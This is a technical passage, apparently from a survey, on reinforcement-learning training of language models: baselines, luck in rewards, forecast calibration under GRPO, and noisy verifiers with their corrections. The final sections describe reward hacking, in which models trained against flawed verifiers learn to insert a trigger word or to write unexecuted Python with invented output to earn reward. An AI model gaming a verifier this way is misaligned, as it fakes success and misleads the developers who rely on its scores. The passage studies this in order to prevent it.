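Shrinking the baseline doesn't bias the gradient, even if it biases the baseline, as long as each response's baseline excludes that response's own reward. Zeng and colleagues also leave out the question's own rewards when they estimate λ. Suppose the other three responses to a question are wrong and the batch average is 0.5. With λ = 0.4, the baseline is 0.2, so the fourth response gets an advantage of +0.8 if it is right and −0.2 if it is wrong, compared with +1 and 0 under leave-one-out.

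Shrinkage reduced the variance of the gradient by 11%, 17%, 32% and 67% in four comparisons with leave-one-out. The gains in accuracy were smaller. Zeng and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with six baselines, using five seeds for each. Shrinkage scored highest with two, four and eight responses, but by less than a point each time. It scored 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9%, while the best of the other five scored 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3%. The weight λ fell during training, as the policy became more consistent and its own averages became more reliable.

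### Chance outside the agent's control

All of these baselines estimate an average over everything that could happen after the prompt. When outside events strongly affect the reward, a baseline can remove more noise by accounting for what did happen. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues illustrate this in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) with a program that assigns arriving jobs to one of two equally fast servers. The best policy is simply to choose the shorter queue. But a burst of large jobs just after a good decision lengthens both queues and makes the return poor, while even a bad decision looks fine if only a few small jobs arrive. An agent with an ordinary value baseline struggled to learn the best policy.

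The input-dependent baseline is the expected return given the current state and the whole sequence of jobs still to come. The agent can't see future jobs when it acts, but the baseline can use them because the training algorithm computes it after the episode, from a record of the jobs that arrived.

The proof starts with one fixed sequence of arrivals. If the agent's action doesn't affect the arrivals, knowing them reveals nothing about the action, so each action still has its usual probability π(a). By the earlier proof, the baseline's average effect is then zero for this sequence. The same is true for every other sequence, so the overall average is also zero.

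Suppose the gamble's draw takes place whether or not the system gambles. The coin-toss policy earns 3 on average when the draw wins and 0.5 when it loses. With these averages as baselines, the update is +1 after a winning draw and −0.25 after a losing one, whichever action the system took. The mean update is still −0.125, but the variance is 0.14, half of what it is with the ordinary value as the baseline. No baseline can remove the other half, because the draw changes which action would have been better.

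For the two servers, the input-dependent baseline cut the variance of the gradient fifty-fold and raised the test reward by 33%. Mao and colleagues also trained simulated robots to walk in random wind, run across floating tiles and follow a moving target. Rewards on new sequences of events were 1.25 to 3 times as high as with the ordinary baseline.

A baseline that depends on a long sequence of events is hard to learn. A network that took the whole sequence as input brought no significant improvement in early tests. Mao and colleagues instead ran the policy several times on the same sequence, adapted a general value network to half of the runs, and used the adapted network as the baseline for the other half. They then swapped the halves, so that no run's baseline depended on its own reward. This method requires a simulator or a recording that can repeat the events.

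### Replaying the same events for several attempts

If a simulator can replay the same random events, every attempt in a group can face them, as in duplicate bridge. Statisticians call this method common random numbers. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) uses it to measure how much of an apparent difference in results is luck. A trained agent in the game Craftax tried several continuations from the same point. Giving all of them the same random events cut the average spread in their results from 0.455 to 0.142, so about 69% of the spread had come from the game's chance events.

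*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) tested the method in training. A two-billion-parameter model learned to handle customer requests in a simulated back office, where a quarter of its tool calls could hit a fault such as an outage or an out-of-date record. In the paired design, all eight attempts at a task shared one schedule of faults. The schedule linked each fault to a particular tool, record and repeat of the call, so attempts that took different paths still met the same fault when they made the same call.

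Sakib defines the luck share as the fraction of the reward's variance that the schedule explains. It was 33% to 38% at the start of training and 44% to 53% after 100 steps. If two attempts use the same schedule, the variance of the difference between their rewards falls by exactly this fraction.

Sharing a draw may not make the gradient less noisy. Suppose four of eight attempts gamble and four play safe. The average payoff of the four gambles has a standard deviation of 0.75 with separate draws, but 1.5 with one shared draw, because all four then win or lose together. Sharing doubles the noise here because the draw affects only one of the two actions. It should help in the example with two servers, since a burst of jobs hurts both choices.

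Sakib gives a counterexample in which a grader wrongly fails one success in ten. When all eight attempts in a group share the grader's error, the group produces no update. The differences between rewards become 9% less variable, but the variance of the gradient rises 2.2-fold. But when every attempt in a group is correct, independent errors create an accidental difference in reward in 57% of groups, and GRPO then penalises a correct attempt. A shared error can't do this, because it fails all the attempts or none. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how wrong verdicts affect training as a whole.

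At eight saved checkpoints, pairing lowered the variance of the mean-centred gradient by 40% to 63% for tool faults and by 21% to 30% for grading errors. The effect on learning was less clear. Over three seeds, agents trained with shared faults solved 66.8% of test tasks under faults, against 61.8% for agents trained without shared faults. Sakib had specified in advance that the average over the whole learning curve must improve by at least 0.03 and that every seed must show a gain. The average gain was 0.037, but one seed showed a small loss, so the result did not meet the criterion. With grading errors, the difference was 0.003.

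Shared schedules may leave fewer groups to learn from. Under tool faults, all attempts received the same reward in more than half of the paired groups, compared with about 13% of the others. Three seeds are too few to tell whether this offset the gain from less noise.

### Events that the action influenced

Subtracting the effect of an event is safe only if the action did not influence the event. Suppose a system runs a machine fast or slow. The machine breaks down on half of the days it runs fast and a tenth of the days it runs slow. A day without a breakdown earns 5, and running fast earns 1 extra whether or not the machine breaks down.

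| Speed | Reward with a breakdown | Reward without one | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Slow | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |

Running slow is better by 1. For a coin-toss policy, the true gradient is −0.25, where a negative sign means running fast less often.

An engineer who treats breakdowns as bad luck might subtract the average of the two rewards in each column, which is 0.5 on days with a breakdown and 5.5 on other days. Running fast then looks 0.5 better than the baseline, and running slow looks 0.5 worse. The update is +0.25 in all four cases, so the correction removes all the noise but trains the system to run fast, which is the wrong choice.

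The proof fails because a breakdown is evidence about which speed was chosen. Before the day starts, fast and slow are equally likely. After a breakdown, the odds are five to one that the machine was running fast, so the terms in the sum no longer cancel. Job arrivals could cause the same problem if, for instance, slow service led users to submit requests twice.

Hindsight credit assignment uses this evidence by estimating the probability that the system took an action, given what happened later, and dividing it by the policy's original probability of taking that action. On days without a breakdown, the chance that the machine was running fast is 0.25/0.70 = 0.36, so the ratio is 0.71. Days without a breakdown make up 70% of all days and each earns 5, so running fast receives 0.7 × 0.71 × 5 = 2.5. Adding its extra 1 gives 3.5, the correct expected reward. The same calculation for running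 slow gives 4.5. If an event has nothing to do with the action, the ratio is 1 and both actions get the same credit for it, so the event doesn't affect the comparison. In practice, a network has to learn the hindsight probabilities, and its errors bias the credit. The ratios also become unreliable for actions that the policy rarely takes.

Counterfactual credit assignment still subtracts a baseline but limits what information the baseline may use. It learns a summary of later events and penalises any summary from which the action can be guessed. It would penalise a summary that recorded the breakdown, but not one that recorded only the state of the machine's parts that morning. Suppose the parts fail at any speed on 10% of days, only at high speed on 40%, and never on the other 50%, which gives the same breakdown rates as before. With a separate baseline for each of these three conditions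 (0.5, 3 and 5.5), the average update is again −0.25.

### Training on forecast outcomes

A forecasting agent can't affect most of the events it predicts, and nobody can replay those events. GRPO samples several forecasts for one question and grades them all against the same outcome.

Training usually rewards forecasts with a proper scoring rule, one that gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

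(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is pure luck, and it is the same for every forecast. The first is smallest when p = q.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and half of the responses in a group say 0.7 while the other half say 0.9. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, so the overconfident forecast scores better. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.49 and 0.81. The 0.7 forecast is better by 0.04 on average, but seven times in ten the update favours the overconfident one. Subtracting the group mean doesn't help, and neither would sampling a thousand responses, because every forecast is scored against the same outcome. The luck averages out only over many questions. It takes about 84 questions like this one for the expected advantage of the 0.7 forecast to reach two standard errors, and about 1,340 to distinguish 0.70 from 0.75 by the same standard.

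Dividing by the standard deviation prevents even this cancellation. The group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. After the division, the overconfident forecast gets an advantage of +1 seven times in ten and −1 three times in ten. Its average advantage is therefore +0.4, so adding more questions makes the training signal favor overconfidence more consistently.

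Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They first trained a minimal model on simulated questions with known probabilities, then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is another proper scoring rule. The calibration error below is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred.

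| Method | Calibration error, simulated data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

On the simulated questions, GRPO ended up giving the lowest available probability to every event whose probability was below 50% and the highest to every event above 50%. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so it hardly changed, and a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

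For questions with several possible answers, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derived the probabilities that the division teaches. In large groups, the policy is pushed towards probabilities proportional to

(true probability of the answer) / (standard deviation of the scores if that answer comes true)

In the example, these are 0.7/0.04 and 0.3/0.16, so the update treats a 70% event as if its probability were 90%. The target changes whenever the policy changes, because the standard deviations depend on the policy's current forecasts. For some forecasts, the division can instead make the policy underconfident.

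Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search dated news articles and forecast 1,028 events from Polymarket. They dropped the division and kept only the group mean. On 230 later events, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score, here summed over all possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading the probability equally over the answers would have scored 0.771. When they put the division back, the forecasts became too extreme and the scores got worse, but accuracy stayed about the same.

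The model forecast most training events from several dates before they resolved, which made 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training on only one date per event gave a Brier score of 0.668. The extra dates helped. They showed the model the same event with different amounts of evidence, but they added no new outcomes, so luck in an event's outcome still affected every forecast of that event.

Other projects have tried or adopted the same change. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared GRPO with a version that omits the division, arguing that the division can dampen the signal from very large forecasting errors. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model with five scoring rules, each time using only the group mean as the baseline.

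Developers can also avoid the luck of the outcome by rewarding forecasts for being close to a market price. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes using market rewards instead of outcome rewards as trading variance for bias, because the model also learns any errors in the price.

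## Random errors in the reward

A baseline reduces the luck in a reward, but it doesn't show whether the verifier judged the response correctly. The easiest mistakes to analyse are random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the response is right or wrong. They weaken the training signal without changing its direction, as long as the verifier is more likely to reward a right response than a wrong one.

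### Error rates and J

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the verifier rewards a wrong response. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the probability that it fails to reward a right one. The FNR is easy to confuse with the share of rejected responses that were right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a rule-based mathematics checker in which that share was over 38%. If 38 of 100 rejected responses were right, and the checker also accepted 300 right ones, the FNR would be 38/338, or about 11%.

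Youden's index combines the two rates:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A wrong response has a true reward of 0 and an average recorded reward of FPR. A right response has a true reward of 1 and an average recorded reward of 1 − FNR. The gap between these averages is J, so one formula covers both cases:

average recorded reward = FPR + J × true reward

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, wrong responses earn 0.1 on average and right ones earn 0.7. The difference, J, is 0.6. Right responses earn more on average whenever J is positive. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below 0 wrong responses earn more.

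An evaluator who knows the error rates can invert the formula to estimate a finished model's true accuracy. If a model scores 52% with this verifier, its true accuracy is about (0.52 − 0.1)/0.6 = 70%. The correction for guessing on a multiple-choice test with k options per question is the same calculation, with an FPR of 1/k and an FNR of zero.

In training, the FPR term is the same for every response, so it has no effect on the average update, like a constant baseline. The average update is therefore J times the one a perfect verifier would produce.

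### Rad and colleagues' learning equation

Rad and colleagues worked out how this affects a model trained with GRPO, including the effect of GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In their simplest case, each response to a question is either right or wrong, and one parameter sets the probability p of a right one. The average advantage of right responses then exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the recorded reward.

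This gap moves the parameter at a speed of p(1 − p) × J/σ. Each small change in the parameter changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so that factor appears twice:

change in p per step = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, and σ = √(r(1 − r)), where r = FPR + Jp is the average recorded reward. Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above 0, accuracy rises towards 100%. If J is 0, accuracy doesn't change systematically, and if J is below 0, accuracy falls towards 0%. If p is exactly 0, accuracy doesn't change however good the verifier is, because the model never produces a correct response to reinforce.

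Rad and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the test suite's verdicts at chosen rates and trained for 1,410 steps, five times per setting. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The last column below gives the equation's predicted learning speed at that accuracy, relative to the speed with clean rewards.

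| FPR | FNR | J | Final accuracy | Change (points) | Predicted initial speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −0.07 |

The equation predicts the direction of change correctly in every row, but it predicts the speed poorly. At J = −0.1 it predicts a slow decline, but the model lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest this is partly because failing models may write longer responses. The training software gives zero to any response that exceeds the length limit, which adds false negatives and lowers J further. The prediction is also for a single question, while the accuracies are averages over easy and hard questions.

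In the two rows with J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the late stage of training, but their result for that stage implies the opposite, since the remaining error after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives and only 1/t with them. The σ in the equation is a better explanation. When the model is usually wrong and the verifier makes only false negatives, nearly all rewards are 0, so σ is small and GRPO's division by σ magnifies the few rewards of 1. When the verifier makes only false positives, about three quarters of the responses earn a 1 and σ is large. For these two settings, false negatives do more harm once the model gets more than half its answers right.

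### How much flipping a model can stand

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions in mathematics training, which makes J = 0.2 on average. Qwen-2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi, who give these exact figures, add that Qwen did not learn when 50% of the rewards were reversed, and that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30%.

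Qwen's resilience to noisy rewards may come partly from skills it had before this training. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded only phrases typical of reasoning, such as "first, I need to". The model's accuracy still peaked at over 70%. Much of the climb from 5% was therefore probably the model starting to use those skills, which even a very noisy reward can bring about.

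Which verdicts flip together also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained two models on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and flipped 10% of the test results in four ways. The table shows the final reward (roughly the share of tests passed) on 90 other problems.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
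| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for the whole group of responses | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each test result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is (1 − f)A − fA = (1 − 2f)A, so the comparison between responses is weakened but not lost. Flipping rewards separately can instead create differences between equally good responses, as in Sakib's example of the unreliable grader. This matters more as the model improves, because more groups then contain only right responses.

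Even when errors affect whole groups, the FPR and FNR don't determine the variance of the training signal. Suppose both rates are 0.2. If one random draw per group decides both kinds of error, 20% of groups have their advantages reversed. If two separate draws decide them, only 4% are reversed, while in another 32% every response gets the same reward and the group provides no signal. The average signal is 0.6 of the clean one in both cases, but separate draws halve its variance.

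Most settings in the four-way comparison were run only once or twice. Plesner and colleagues ran whole-group flips on Qwen3 8B three to six times per setting, and average reward stayed within 1 point of the clean result up to a flip rate of 20%. However, the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Some of the apparent tolerance may also come from the model learning the format. They never flipped the penalty for leaving out a code block, and the untrained model often failed to finish its response, so the model could still have learned from the reward even if the verdicts on correctness were useless.

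### Delay or lasting loss

According to the learning equation, training reaches the same final accuracy for any positive J, and reward errors only increase the number of steps needed. In experiments, however, runs with noisy rewards often end with lower accuracy than runs with clean ones. The simplest explanation is that training stops after a fixed number of steps, before the noisy runs catch up.

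Suppose a model initially solves a question 10% of the time, and the reward has an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.3. Solving the equation numerically shows that reaching 90% takes about 1.9 times as long as with clean rewards. Going from 90% to 99% takes about five times as long, because false negatives keep σ large when it would otherwise shrink. If training stops when the clean run reaches 99%, the noisy run is at about 93%. More training would close this 6-point gap, though it could be mistaken for a lasting loss. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb, 1/J times as many steps, underestimates the training needed for the final stretch.

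Regularisation can make the loss permanent. Many developers add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the original model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that accuracy then settles at a lower level when rewards are noisy. Their formula for that level can be written in log-odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + J/(βσ)

where p₀ is the original model's accuracy on the question and β is the strength of the penalty. With p₀ = 30%, β = 1 and the same error rates as before, accuracy settles at 59%, while clean rewards would take it to nearly 100%. With β = 0.01, both end above 99.9%. The penalty can therefore explain a large permanent loss only if it is strong. The formula also assumes that every update goes all the way to the best policy for its objective, which real updates don't.

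El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points without any correction. They used a fixed budget, a KL penalty and no clipping. Clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, keeps a batch of wrong verdicts from moving the policy too far. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so some of the loss came from the lack of clipping.

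The model matters at least as much. With an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.4, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points on MATH, while Qwen3-4B lost 27. The learning equation has no term that could account for this difference. It also can't explain a result that Gupta and Joshi describe, in which entirely random rewards (J = 0) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

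Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that clipping amplifies this model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. A Qwen model's result on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a noisy verifier is good enough.

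### Making the rewards right on average

If the error rates are known, the formula for the average recorded reward also gives a correction:

corrected reward = (recorded reward − FPR)/J

Wang, Liu and Li introduced this correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020), which dealt with control problems rather than language. Natarajan and colleagues had used the same idea in 2013 to train classifiers on wrongly labelled data. Cai and colleagues call it the backward correction.

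With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.3, a recorded 1 becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a recorded 0 becomes −0.1/0.6 = −0.167. The averages are then exactly the true rewards:

- Right responses: 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.167) = 1
- Wrong responses: 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.167) = 0

Each corrected reward is inaccurate on its own. A wrong response that the verifier accepts now gets a reward of 1.5 instead of 1, and only the slightly negative reward for other wrong responses offsets this. Dividing by J also divides the variance by J², as the table shows for equal error rates and a model that is right half the time.

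| FPR and FNR | J | Corrected value of a 1 | Corrected value of a 0 | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 6.25 |

At J = 0.2, measuring the average reward to a given precision takes 25 times as many responses as with a perfect verifier. Leaving the rewards uncorrected doesn't remove the need for these extra responses, because the difference between right and wrong responses is then only a fifth as large. The correction restores the size of that difference but can't recover the information lost through the verifier's errors.

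### Why the correction has to come after normalisation

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes any correction that only shifts and rescales the rewards. If the verifier accepts one of four responses, the recorded rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 give an advantage of 1.73 to the accepted response and −0.58 to each of the others. The corrected rewards 1.5, −0.167, −0.167, −0.167 give the same advantages.

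Cai and colleagues therefore use their corrected values in place of GRPO's advantages. El Mansouri and colleagues still subtract the mean, but one version of their method omits the division, and the other divides by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. To get this estimate, they subtract the variance due to verifier errors from the variance of the corrected rewards, then take the square root. In the example with error rates of 0.1 and 0.3 and a model that is right half the time, the subtraction gives 0.67 − 0.42 = 0.25, the correct variance. In a small group the estimated variance can be negative, so they impose a minimum.

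If the division is left out, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. When one pair of error rates applies to all questions, as in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, this has the same effect as giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty and taking larger steps. A developer could change those settings directly, without knowing the error rates. The correction would do more if the rates differed between groups of questions and the developer knew each pair, because it would then stop the questions with the noisiest verdicts from counting too little.

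### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues' second method needs only the FNR. It replaces the advantage with FNR for a recorded 1 and with FNR − 1 for a recorded 0. With an FNR of 0.3 these weights are +0.3 and −0.7, and their averages are:

- Right responses: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0
- Wrong responses: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.6

On average, the correction leaves right responses alone and makes wrong ones less likely, with a strength equal to J. Because probabilities sum to 1, this makes right responses more likely, and the average update is J times the update from error-free rewards. The correction doesn't divide by J, so the variance doesn't become very large when J is small.

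Both weights equal the recorded reward minus (1 − FNR), so the forward correction just subtracts a constant baseline. Here the baseline is 0.7, the average recorded reward of a model that is always right. A constant baseline doesn't change the average update, so a wrong estimate of the FNR doesn't change the average direction of training. This probably explains why Cai and colleagues saw little change in accuracy when they set the estimate between 0.1 and 0.3 and the true FNR was 0.2. The backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates, which makes its divisor too small.

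### Estimating the error rates

To measure the error rates, someone has to check a sample of verdicts against a better standard. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They kept half of the answers as they were, made the other half wrong by changing numbers, and scored them all with reward models (networks that grade responses). One reward model had a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.216 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.324, so its J (1 − FPR − FNR) was 0.46. Another had an FPR of 0.020 and an FNR of 0.392, for a J of 0.59. A reward model for code had an FPR of 0.53 and an FNR of 0.233, so its J was only 0.24.

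With 747 right and 747 wrong answers, J is guaranteed to be within 0.11 of its true value with 95% confidence. An ordinary standard error gives a tighter margin, about 0.045, for the first reward model. Neither margin addresses the larger worry that an answer with an altered number may be easier to catch than a model's own mistake.

Cai and colleagues estimate the FNR during training instead. A rule-based checker grades every response, and a small language model called TinyV rechecks a random sample of the rejected ones. Suppose the checker accepts 100 responses and rejects 300, and TinyV overturns 3 of 30 rechecked rejections. That suggests 30 false negatives among the 300 rejections, so the FNR is about 30/(100 + 30) = 23%. A moving average smooths the estimate and lets it follow changes in the policy. The method treats every accepted response as correct, which is reasonable for a strict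 checker, and it relies on TinyV's verdicts.

### What the corrections gained

These are some of El Mansouri and colleagues' accuracies with artificial noise, without the division by the standard deviation:

| Model and test | FPR, FNR | Clean rewards | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
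| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.2, 0.3 | 65.7% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The correction helped in every row, but in the third row the corrected run beat the clean one. El Mansouri and colleagues think the correction may prevent overfitting. It seems at least as likely that the clean run had a poor step size or scored low by chance, since a correction can at best recover the clean reward on average. With real reward models, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics and 0.1 to 1.5 in code.

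Another of their comparisons shows how much luck can change the result of a run. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with standard GRPO, and again with corrected rewards but the usual normalisation. They prove that this normalisation cancels the correction, so both runs used the same algorithm. One reached 76.5% and the other 72.8%. That difference can only be noise, though they take the lower figure as evidence that correcting the rewards alone does harm. Their full correction reached 79.1%, a gain of 2.7 points over the first run, which is smaller than the gap between the two identical methods.

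Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction with a real rule-based checker. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Checker with rechecks by TinyV | Rechecks and forward correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
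| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker, while using TinyV's verdicts directly as rewards lowered accuracy for three of the four models. The correction also replaces GRPO's normalised advantages with a fixed baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from knowing the FNR. Training with some other constant baseline would separate the effect of knowing the FNR from the effect of fixing the baseline.

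The same doubt applies to their hardest test, in which the FNR was 0.05 for answers in some formats and 0.45 for others, and the FPR was 0.2. J was positive for both groups, so the learning equation predicts slower progress. Uncorrected training instead lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9% respectively. Something other than a weaker signal must have hurt the uncorrected run, and GRPO's normalisation is an obvious possible cause.

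## Reward errors that change with the policy

The corrections for random errors assume that the error rates stay the same while the model learns. But many verifier errors are systematic, meaning that they depend on a feature of the response, such as its format, its length or a particular phrase. A model can learn to change that feature, which changes the error rate. It can exploit a systematic false positive if it produces the feature that triggers the error often enough for training to reinforce it.

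### A correction that rewards the wrong thing

Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and its verifier's only flaw is that it always rewards responses containing a certain feature, such as a stock opening phrase. The feature appears in 2% of responses, equally often in right and wrong ones. The false-positive rate (FPR) is then 0.02 and the false-negative rate (FNR) is zero. J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, is 0.98, close to the perfect score of 1.

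The backward correction turns a recorded 1 into (1 − 0.02)/0.98 = 1 and a recorded 0 into −0.02/0.98 = −0.02. Responses with the feature always get 1, while responses without it average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.02) = 0.49. The true reward averages 0.5 with or without the feature, but the corrected reward averages 0.51 higher with it, so training makes the feature more common.

Updating the error rates as the feature spreads makes this worse. The table assumes that accuracy stays at 50%.

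| Responses with the feature | J, measured again | Corrected reward with the feature | Corrected reward without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.98 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1 | −4 |

The gap between the last two columns is 0.5/J, so it grows as J falls. The updated correction still gives the model's overall accuracy correctly, 50% in every row, while the original rates would put it at 95% in the last row. The updated correction is therefore enough for scoring a finished model, but training compares responses with one another, and the correction gets that comparison wrong.

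How far the feature spreads depends on how quickly the model learns the task. If a share p of answers is right and a share f of responses has the feature, independently of whether the answer is right, the average recorded reward is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − f). A small rise in p increases this average in proportion to 1 − f, and a small rise in f increases it in proportion to 1 − p. If the model soon answers nearly everything correctly, the feature can therefore add little reward, and the same is true of correct answers if the feature spreads first.

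### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors on a task with exact answers, so they could track true accuracy throughout training. Each question was a sum of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used four responses to each of 64 new questions. They added one error at a time to a perfect verifier and measured accuracy on 500 other questions.

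| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rewards answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
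| Rewards any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that the random errors and the format error only delayed learning, because accuracy rose more slowly but ended near the clean result. That doesn't fit the OLMo run in which the verifier rejected half of the right answers. It ended 13.5 points below the clean result, so either 500 steps were too few for it to catch up or the errors did more than delay learning.

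With the 10% tolerance and with "Certainly", accuracy rose and then plateaued. Under the tolerance, the FPR reached nearly 1 by about step 50, so almost every response earned the same reward and the model had almost nothing to learn from. Accuracy didn't fall, because getting close to the answer doesn't conflict with getting it right. Much of Qwen's loss under "Certainly" was in how reliably it answered correctly, since with 16 attempts at a question it still found the answer 90.0% of the time, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

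The "python" rule caused a collapse. The model learned to write Python-like code that was never run and then make up the output. With "Certainly", the model only put the word at the start of a mostly sound calculation.

A verifier with a lower error rate can even do more damage. When Egashira and colleagues kept only the upper or lower half of the tolerance around the true value, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches a model to overestimate or underestimate. The main pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses held across three seeds, with two other training algorithms, and for a 32-billion-parameter model.

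### What the trigger brings with it

To explain these outcomes, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, computed with the perfect verifier, of the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are right more often than others.

Suppose that in the example where 2% of responses have a feature, those responses now have a different accuracy, while the others are still right half the time.

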